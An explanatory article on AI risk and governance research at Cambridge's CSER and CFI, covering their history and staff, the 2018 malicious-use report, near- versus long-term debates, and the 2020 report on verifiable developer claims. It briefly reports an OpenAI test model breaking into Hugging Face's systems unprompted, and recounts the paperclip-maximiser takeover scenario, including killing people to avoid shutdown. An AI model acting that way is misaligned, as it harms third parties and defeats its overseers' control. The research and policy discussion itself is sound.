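# AI risk and governance research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

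## The Cambridge centres and their joint programme on AI

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies dangers that could end human civilisation or the human species, and ways to reduce them. It was founded in 2012 by Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. The centre's *About us* page lists artificial intelligence as one of its four areas of work, alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

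AI still took up much of CSER's early effort. In 2015 the centre helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter supporting work on safe and beneficial AI, signed by thousands of researchers. A second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), followed in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding executive director, had helped develop the proposal. In an announcement carried by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, he explained that CFI would build on CSER's work on "high-level AI" and put concerns about it in a broader context, alongside questions about autonomous weapons and kinds of intelligence.

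The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies a broad range of subjects. *About the project* lists algorithmic transparency, consciousness, feminist AI, automated warfare and the effects of AI on democracy among them. The centre has partner groups at Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Roughly speaking, CFI researchers study the consequences of AI in general, including catastrophe, whereas researchers at CSER study AI as one of the possible causes of catastrophe.

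Both centres now sit inside the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* describes the institute's launch in November 2023, which added a third member, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose staff build AI systems themselves. At its launch, ITH presented itself as an umbrella under which the three centres would continue their own work. They still have separate heads, and ITH's *People* directory for 2026 lists Sonja Amadae as director of CSER and Rachel Adams and Stephen Cave as leaders of CFI.

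Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became CSER's director in July 2023, and Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, followed in March 2025. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, her research covers nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks.

### AI: Futures and Responsibility

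AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) is a joint programme of the two centres, covering their shared interests in AI. The University of Cambridge describes its three aims as interconnected. Its researchers try to understand which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society. They develop recommendations for steering those effects and reducing the risks now. They also work with partners in government, industry and civil society to get the recommendations adopted.

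"Extreme or long-lasting" covers more than human extinction. It includes, for instance, a change in who holds political power, which could last for generations without killing anyone. For its second aim, AI: Futures and Responsibility says on its website that it is looking for interventions "likely to be robustly beneficial across a range of potential futures", because nobody knows how AI will develop. A robust measure would help whether progress is fast or slow, and whichever danger proves to be the serious one. A good candidate is letting outsiders check what AI companies claim about their products, the subject of a 2020 report with several Cambridge authors. But measures that suit every forecast tend to be modest, and someone who is confident of a particular disaster will want something stronger and more specific.

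The third aim extends the programme's work beyond academic research. Its members have made recommendations to the British government, the European Union and the United Nations. They have also argued, in a series of papers from 2018 onwards, against describing AI development as a race between countries.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has led AI:FAR, with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher on AI ethics and policy, as deputy director for part of that time. The group existed by April 2021, when its web address appeared in *Meet the Researcher* (2021), a staff interview with Whittlestone by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Ó hÉigeartaigh was also interim director of CSER for a time. He planned to concentrate more on AI governance and safety once Connelly's appointment freed him from that job, according to *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum.

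### Five terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People could survive but still lose those prospects, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

The meaning of "existential risk" varies within Cambridge. A University of Cambridge fundraising page, titled *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, limits the term to threats to the existence of the whole species, whereas CSER says it aims to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". A collapse from which people later recovered would be catastrophic but not existential. The same is probably true of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which Connelly has warned could fill the sky with soot and cause a global famine.

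The plainest example for AI is extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News reported the estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. It is one researcher's personal judgement, not a measured frequency.

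AI governance means the laws, institutions, norms and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. The European Union's AI Act is one such law. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and in 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release. Company practice also matters. CBS News reported that Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1 with security bodies outside the United States, which include the institute.

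Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, or developers can adapt it to them. GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model in autumn 2026. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is, so a rule on "frontier AI" covers different systems from one year to the next.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), drafted for a conference of AI researchers and officials, adds that such a system would be highly autonomous and could do most economically valuable remote work as well as people do. An example would be a single system that could replace an accountant, a programmer and a translator without supervision. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it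 can only play chess.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might outdo the best mathematicians, negotiators and engineers by as much as a chess program outdoes a grandmaster. Song and colleagues set the bar slightly higher, at all cognitive tasks. They claim no special authority for their glossary, since researchers use these terms differently. Two people who disagree about how near AGI is may therefore have different things in mind.

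### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is an early example of how the Cambridge researchers work. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of CSER led the project, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The workshop brought together AI researchers and specialists in fields such as computer security, drones and counter-terrorism. The organisers then turned the discussion into a long report with twenty-six authors and a list of recommendations.

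Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI that already existed or looked plausible within about five years. They expected attacks that once needed skilled labour to become cheap, so more people could carry them out against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, some that no human could perform and others that exploited weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Attacks in general would become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace.

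The authors sorted the threats into three domains:

- **Digital security.** AI could automate the work behind a cyberattack. Spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim, takes time for a person and very little for a machine.
- **Physical security.** Attackers could use swarms of small drones, or cause self-driving cars to crash.
- **Political security.** Governments could use AI to analyse surveillance data on whole populations, and propagandists could use it to aim messages at individuals or to fake video.

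The report's main recommendations were more about how people should work together than about particular rules. It recommended that policymakers collaborate closely with technical researchers, and that researchers take the possible misuse of their work seriously when choosing what to study and publish. It urged the field to adopt practices from computer security, where specialists routinely attack their own systems to find flaws and report flaws privately before announcing them. It also called for a wider range of people to join the discussion. Its most contentious suggestion was that researchers should sometimes withhold results that would be easy to abuse. Openness helps attackers, but it also helps defenders and anyone who wants to check a finding, and the report left the question of how to weigh these effects to further work.

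Its evidence was expert judgement, supported by laboratory demonstrations and invented scenarios. That was reasonable for threats that had mostly not happened yet, but it gave readers little idea of how likely each one was. The three domains have lasted fairly well. In 2026, *Експертите од Кембриџ предупредуваат* ("Cambridge experts warn"), an article from the Macedonian service of the Turkish news agency Anadolu, described a new CSER report on misuse. The new report covers cheaper cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, which correspond to the digital, physical and political domains, and adds biological and chemical threats. A news agency's summary is weak evidence for the details, but the two reports clearly cover similar threats.

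"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) deliberately excludes harm with no malicious human behind it. According to CBS News, an AI model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own in July 2026. The damage resembles a digital security case, but nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face, and advice about deterring criminals or watching hostile states would not have prevented it.

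### Who wrote what, and where they work now

Four of the 2018 report's twenty-six authors were at CSER (Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, SJ Beard and Haydn Belfield), so calling it "Cambridge research" would be a stretch. The others included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later left to co-found Anthropic. These affiliations are not easy to see on CSER's page about Avin, which lists the report among related resources with every author's name but no employers. The same page includes the 2020 report on checkable claims, which has fifty-nine authors, and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), which has twenty-one and whose first author, Toby Shevlane, was at Google DeepMind.

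Counting authors can also understate Cambridge's part. Avin was co-lead author of both the 2018 and the 2020 reports, according to the University of Cambridge's *Shahar Avin*, and a co-lead shapes a document far more than its fortieth author does. Most of these works can fairly be described as written with help from Cambridge researchers, whose contributions varied in size.

Distinguishing CSER's work from CFI's is even harder because some people belong to both. Ó hÉigeartaigh is listed under CSER in the list of contributors that Song and colleagues published in May 2025, but as an associate director and programme director at CFI in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's 2026 *Academic staff* list. Research on measuring what AI systems can do is based more at CFI, where Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Jonathan Prunty, who both work on AI evaluation, hold their posts. But Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh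 co-wrote several of the earlier papers on measurement with José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Valencia.

Researchers also change institutions, and their old papers stay on their former centres' pages. Whittlestone left Cambridge for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks. CLTR announced her as Head of AI Policy and one of its first two hires beyond the founding team, and an undated GovAI profile, *Jess Whittlestone*, still lists her there. She moved before *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* came out, so her name on that paper does not indicate Cambridge involvement, though Avin's does.

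Belfield joined CSER in January 2017 as a research associate and project manager, and most of his publications concern the security implications of AI. An undated biography, the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*, describes him as a doctoral candidate in international relations who still holds his CSER post. But the Institute for Technology and Humanity does not list him in its 2026 directory, which suggests that he has since left. His present employer is unclear. Avin remains at CSER, and the institute's *Shahar Avin* gives his 2026 title as Assistant Research Professor.

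AI:FAR probably still exists in 2026 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in charge, but it is unclear how much new work is done under its name. *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists him as AI:FAR's Programme Director, and *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a biography on the website of the London defence think tank RUSI, lists him as its Director. Both use the present tense, but neither is dated. The institute's 2026 staff list gives his title as "Programme Director" without naming the programme. The misuse report that Anadolu described is credited to CSER, with no mention of AI:FAR.

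## Connecting present harms and catastrophic risks from AI

People who study the dangers of AI fall into two loose groups. One works on harms that AI systems already cause, such as racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole, surveillance by facial recognition, and the loss of jobs to automation. The other works on catastrophes that much more capable systems might cause, including human extinction. Writers usually call these concerns "near-term" and "long-term", or call the two fields AI ethics and AI safety. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the groups "presentists" and "futurists" and urged them to reconcile.

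Each group has a plausible reason for its priorities. Present harms are well understood, whereas catastrophes are uncertain but would be far worse. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody can yet do productive work on either. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, thinks being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he says bias also needs urgent attention.

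The AI ethics and AI safety camps have often been hostile to each other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected to find each camp accusing the other of stealing attention. Häggström, a mathematician, admits that his sympathies lie with AI safety.

### Links between the two sets of problems

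In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it is a mistake to treat near-term and long-term concerns as unconnected. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had invited them to contribute.

They argue that people who worry about the distant future should care about present problems, because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could affect what happens later. They add that people who work on present problems can use the first group's forecasting and contingency planning.

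The first half of the argument depends on path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to limit later ones. Suppose a government lets its police secretly buy facial recognition systems. A later government that wanted to control a far more powerful surveillance system would inherit the contracts and a police force used to secrecy. This example shows that present and future problems can be linked, but the strength of the links will vary, and a rule about parole software may have no bearing on superintelligence.

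### Four dimensions instead of two camps

Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, then at CFI, questioned the labels "near-term" and "long-term" in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They pointed out that people used these terms to mean several things at once, including when a problem arises, how advanced the AI behind it is, and how long its effects last. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those that society faces today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

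This looseness has led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument had never depended on that. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

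They proposed four dimensions to replace the single distinction. Each is a scale, and a problem can occupy a point or a range on it. The table applies the dimensions to AI-generated disinformation, though the placements in the last column are debatable.

| Dimension | What it asks | AI-generated disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems? | Mostly today's AI, though better systems could make it more persuasive |
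| Impacts | Do the effects come soon or much later? | Both: a fake recording could sway a vote next week, and a loss of trust in evidence could last for decades |
| Certainty | Do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative? | Fakes certainly exist, but their lasting effect on public trust is uncertain |
| Extremity | How large is the harm? | Anything from one ruined reputation to a country that cannot agree on basic facts in an emergency |

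Under the old division, disinformation counts as a near-term problem because existing systems can produce it. Researchers on long-term risk would probably leave it to others, and researchers on present harms would probably consider only its effect on the next election. Neither group would have much reason to ask what happens to a country whose citizens have been unable to tell real recordings from fake ones for thirty years.

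Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this combination of fairly ordinary AI and long-lasting effects, and they placed most of their own work there. Their other examples included unfair algorithms that make inequality harder to reverse, and products that depend on large amounts of data and gradually change what people expect to keep private.

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a similar case for studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead. It appeals to the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology's effects are hard to predict, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. Research on present harms tends to follow scandals, such as the data breaches in a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in London. Research on human-level AI is often too abstract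 to guide decisions today. An intermediate horizon might avoid both problems, but forecasts of AI fifteen years ahead could easily be wrong.

The term "long-term" also fits AI risk less well than it once did. Häggström notes that a respected 2020 analysis put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He wants people to stop using the term. Describing risks along separate dimensions works better as timelines change, because a catastrophe can be extreme and speculative and still be only a few years away.

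The four dimensions do not determine what researchers should work on. Two researchers could place disinformation at the same points on all four and still disagree about how fast AI will improve, or whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone recognised this and advised researchers to state such assumptions openly. This is sensible advice, but it will resolve only disputes that come from misunderstanding.

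### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Another approach is to leave real disagreements unresolved. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested that the two camps make "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Charlotte Stix was a doctoral candidate at Eindhoven University of Technology and coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas was at CSER.

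People make an incompletely theorised agreement when they agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two judges might both strike down a law, one because it restricts liberty and the other because it treats people unequally. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least for now, and the practical problem is urgent.

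Disinformation is one of their examples. Someone concerned with present harms wants to stop people deceiving voters, while someone concerned with catastrophe may worry that a society which cannot agree on facts would fail to recognise or respond to a serious danger. Both could support a law like California's, which requires bots to identify themselves, without having to discuss superintelligence first.

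Stix and Maas saw similar opportunities in norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and in rules on military AI, where activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years. They also hoped for agreement on limiting AI that manipulates people. Tools that steer consumers today could help a future government make its values permanent, so both camps have a reason to restrict them. Outside audits of AI systems would probably suit both camps too, and protests by technology workers have already brought them together.

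Why hurry? Stix and Maas expected AI policy to become more rigid as public attitudes and commercial interests hardened. They also feared that politicians would treat quarrelling experts as competing interest groups and discount all of them. They offered three historical cases:

- **Nanotechnology.** A public dispute in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature, and it may have cost researchers a chance to influence policy.
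- **Recombinant DNA.** In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for altering genetic material, which encouraged an informed public debate.
- **Missile defence.** In the 1950s and 1960s a community of natural and social scientists united against anti-ballistic missile systems. They persuaded key American officials and helped prepare the way for the treaty of 1972 that limited such systems.

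Three selected cases are weak evidence that unity generally works, and the missile treaty also needed two governments that wanted it. None of the cases clearly shows two camps backing the same policy for different reasons, as the proposal requires, so they support the goal of unity more than the proposed method of achieving it.

Stix and Maas themselves discuss several weaknesses. An agreement may be brittle because its supporters have not worked out its limits. Supporters of a bot-disclosure law might discover after it passes that only half of them also want to ban the public release of the underlying models. An early agreement might also cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy.

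They think the worst outcome is an agreement so vague that it changes nothing. Almost anyone can agree that developers should build AI responsibly, but such an agreement discourages further argument about principles without producing a rule that a company could break. They therefore want agreements tied to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

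People who work on present harms would lose more than they gained from cooperation if talk of extinction drew attention and legislation away from those harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". It suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, quotes the editorial at length and responds to it in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

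*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, makes a milder version of the complaint. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that AGI and superintelligence get outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

The strict form of the objection assumes that total attention is fixed, so any attention given to extinction is taken from present harms. As Häggström points out, the total might grow. News about extinction risk could interest people in the dangers of AI generally, and some of them might go on to read about bias or privacy. It is not obvious which effect is larger, so both need to be measured.

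*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tests the effect of such narratives on public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

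In each experiment, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The main questions, not all of which appeared in every experiment, were whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

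In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But participants in every group of the third experiment still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of risk as about equally serious if they happened.

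One result did fit the distraction objection. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated seriousness of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third experiment showed a small rise, which could easily be chance, but it was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants and asked everyone to rate all the statements instead of one of each kind. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

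In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, drew a much stronger conclusion that the experiments do not support, declaring that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

These experiments could not have detected whether talk of extinction has delayed a law on algorithmic bias or diverted a grant. A participant can give high scores to both bias and extinction, but a legislator has limited committee time and a foundation has a limited budget. Legislators also hear about AI for years from lobbyists, at summits and in the news, and a few headlines in an online survey are a poor approximation of that.

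Evidence about resources is limited. Häggström describes a 2023 study in which Grunewald found that several measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of that year, after two widely publicised open letters about extreme risk in the spring. But OpenAI had also just released GPT-4, which probably raised interest in almost everything about AI, and AI ethics might have gained even more without the letters.

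Warnings about extinction may be a weak way to raise public concern about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rises when the harms are close to people's own lives, such as job loss or damage to mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and want to mobilise the public, so other researchers should check the finding. If it is right, campaigners against extreme risks have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

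Price defends discussing extinction on different grounds. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100. Price thinks the risk from a technology that could kill everyone should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million.

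Price accepts that, in general, this principle would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster, but he says that this objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. His argument works well against people who want the subject dropped. It does not help a funder decide how to divide money between work on extinction and work on bias, both of which he recommends.

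### The cost to work on extreme risk

Similar reasoning can lead to the opposite objection. If extinction would be so much worse than any present harm, people trying to prevent it might lose by joining a broader coalition. This argument is easy to construct, but Häggström found few published complaints of this kind, and the AI safety researchers he spoke to hardly ever objected to AI ethicists' work.

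A policy that both camps can support has to be worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. That excludes measures justified mainly by an extreme danger, such as a halt to the development of more capable AI. A measure both could support, such as requiring bots to identify themselves, would do nothing to restrain a superintelligence trying to take control. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's fear of extinction within a decade could see two years spent on a disclosure law as a serious waste of time.

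Stix and Maas can partly answer this objection, because they never proposed that the camps merge. They accept that some policies will matter to only one group, and anyone who joins an agreement on disinformation can still campaign for a halt. The objection is stronger if the shared work takes up most of experts' time, or if a government passes an easy law and then claims to have dealt with the dangers of AI.

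### Decisive and accumulative risk

Both objections treat present harms and extinction as separate problems that compete for resources. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways such a catastrophe might happen.

A decisive risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe that comes as one sudden, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power stations to make more paperclips, which also makes it harder to stop, and it kills people because they might switch it off.

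An accumulative risk builds up from smaller disruptions, none of which would be existential alone. These disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Many AI systems contribute, and each affects only part of society at first. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, fairly ordinary capabilities would have an extreme and lasting impact.

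Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance is everywhere and people censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots begin. Efforts to restore order fail because years of disinformation have left people distrustful of one another. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

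Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but poor evidence that their effects are permanent, since the world economy did not collapse for good. The scenario likewise gives more reason to think that recovery would be hard than impossible. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic risk, which avoids this problem.

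Kasirzadeh recommends combining different protections for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk, she recommends central controls on advanced AI, similar to those against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system.

If Kasirzadeh is right, a law against disinformation could help to prevent an existential catastrophe, and people who care only about extreme risk would have a reason to support it. She acknowledges that this does not hold for every present harm. Biased parole software is a serious injustice, but it has little connection to a global collapse. Someone who thinks a sudden takeover by a superintelligence is much more likely than a slow collapse can accept her whole argument and still put most of their effort into preventing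 the takeover.

Deciding between these priorities would require knowing roughly how likely each route is, which her paper does not estimate. Critics might also say that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real and answers that researchers should therefore build monitoring systems and computer simulations. She does not say how to set the thresholds these systems would need. Without thresholds, a regulator who saw trust in news falling and cyberattacks increasing could not tell how close a country was to collapse.

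## Making developers' safety claims checkable

Anyone monitoring the risks of AI needs accurate information about AI systems, and the companies that build them hold most of it. In the late 2010s, what these companies told the public consisted mainly of ethics principles, which typically promised that AI would be safe, fair and respectful of privacy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) reported that more than 80 organisations had published such principles. Outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was keeping its promises, partly because they were so vague that nobody knew what would count as breaking them.

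Rival developers have the same difficulty. Suppose two makers of self-driving cars would both like to spend another six months on testing. Each can delay without falling behind only if the other delays too. Neither can see what the other is doing, so both may skip the extra tests.

The 2020 report, which Shahar Avin of CSER co-led, grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 and proposed ten ways to make developers' promises checkable. Its central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement that is precise enough to be proved false and can be checked against evidence. "Two outside laboratories tested this model for help with making pathogens, and here are their results" is a verifiable claim, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be one. The evidence will rarely prove a claim, but it can justify more confidence than a press release.

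Brundage and colleagues took their way of organising evidence from safety engineering. In the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, which the nuclear and aviation industries use, an engineer makes a claim, gives the evidence for it, and states the argument that connects them. The argument is easy to forget, but test results from March are evidence about a model released in June only if there is good reason to think the March and June versions behave alike.

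### Audits, red teams, bounties and incident reports

Four of the ten mechanisms are institutional, meaning they work through organisations and incentives. The most familiar is third-party auditing. A developer may have good reasons to keep its data and code private, but secrecy also makes false claims hard to detect. An outside auditor can examine the private material in confidence and report whether the developer's public statements are accurate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* described several possible arrangements, from a public body with the power to punish to private firms competing to meet safety goals set by a government. It did not choose between them, and recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

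A red team attacks a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses before a real enemy does. A team testing a language model might spend weeks trying to get it to give instructions for making a poison. The authors wanted red-teamers from different companies to form a professional community that published its methods and shared its costs, which would help smaller developers. They also warned that red-teamers who all used the same methods could all miss the same flaws.

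Bias and safety bounties would pay outsiders for finding faults in AI systems. Software companies already pay for reports of security flaws, which gives hackers a legal alternative to selling the flaws. Academics and journalists had found many of the known problems with AI, including racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients, but had no formal way to report them. Faults in AI can be harder to deal with than ordinary bugs because the developer may not know how to fix them. The authors thought paying for reports of such faults could still be worthwhile, since users benefit from an accurate warning.

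Incident sharing means telling other developers when an AI system has behaved unexpectedly and caused or nearly caused harm. A company that reports an incident bears all the embarrassment while its competitors benefit from the lesson, so most companies have a reason not to report. The proposed remedy was a neutral organisation that would collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement, remove the names and put the cases in a shared database. This would spread lessons but could not show that any company had reported everything.

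### Logs, explanations and private data

The software mechanisms produce evidence about particular AI systems. An audit trail is a log of the steps in building, testing and running a system. Without one, an auditor has to rely on people's memories. Nuclear power and other industries have standards for what to record, but AI had none in 2020. The authors asked standards bodies to write standards for safety-critical uses of AI and publish them free of charge.

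Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs. A useful explanation has to be both understandable and accurate. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation given is low income. That explanation is clear but false, and it could make people trust a system they should question. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warned of this risk and called for more interpretability research aimed at helping auditors.

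Privacy-preserving machine learning covers several techniques for training models on personal data without exposing it. In federated learning, for example, each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Encrypted computation lets a model work on data that its developer cannot read.

Another technique, differential privacy, adds random noise. The authors explain it with a survey in which people flip coins. Suppose a hospital asks its staff whether they have ever falsified a record. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. If *p* is the share of staff who have falsified a record, the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. If 40% answer "yes", the hospital can estimate that *p* is 30%, but it cannot tell whether any particular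 "yes" is a confession.

These techniques support narrow but valuable claims about who can learn what from a person's data. In 2020, few developers outside the largest companies had the skills to use the techniques, so the authors asked for shared tools and common performance standards.

### Chips and computing power

Some claims depend on the hardware. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that other programs cannot read, even after an attacker has broken into the rest of the computer. iPhones use one to store data about their owners' faces. Hardware can also sign a statement about which software it is running, so a customer can check remotely that a company is providing the model it advertised. Researchers have broken some enclaves, but this is difficult.

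In 2020 secure enclaves were available on ordinary processors but not on the specialised chips that developers use for the largest models. On ordinary processors, using an enclave could have little effect on speed or accuracy. In one experiment cited in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, training an image model in an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and the model's final accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. The paper recommended that industry and universities develop similar protection for AI chips.

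High-precision compute measurement would record how much computing power a project used. An auditor who found that a company had far more computing power than its declared projects needed could ask what the rest was for. Regulators can also base rules on measured compute. But developers had no standard way to measure computing power, because chips can calculate at different levels of precision and many projects start from a model someone else trained. The authors suggested that at least one laboratory try a complete account of a single project, but did not think everyone should have to do the same.

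Finally, they proposed that governments buy more computing power for academics. University researchers have less financial interest in a company's success, but they often cannot afford to repeat its experiments. Computing power would help them only if they could also access the model or build a similar one.

### How to check a claim about dangerous capabilities

A developer could truthfully announce, "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release," even if the only test was one employee spending an afternoon asking the model about explosives. A more useful statement would name the capabilities, the model version tested, the testers, and the result that would have delayed the release. The table shows what most of the mechanisms could add to such a statement.

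| Mechanism | Evidence it could supply | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | An outsider's confirmation that the tests took place and that the developer described them accurately | Whether the auditor saw everything relevant |
| Red teaming | Dangerous tasks that the model completed, or failed to complete, under attack | Whether a more skilled attacker would succeed |
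| Audit trail | Dated logs of which version the testers used | Whether the tests were any good |
| Interpretability | Clues about why the model failed a dangerous task | Whether the explanation is faithful to the model |
| Secure hardware | A signed record that customers are using the version that testers examined | Whether that version is safe |
| Compute measurement | Signs of further training after the tests | What the further training changed |
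| Compute for academics | Repeat tests by people with no financial stake | Anything about models they cannot obtain |
| Bounties | Dangers that the original tests missed | Whether a lack of reports means safety or a lack of effort |
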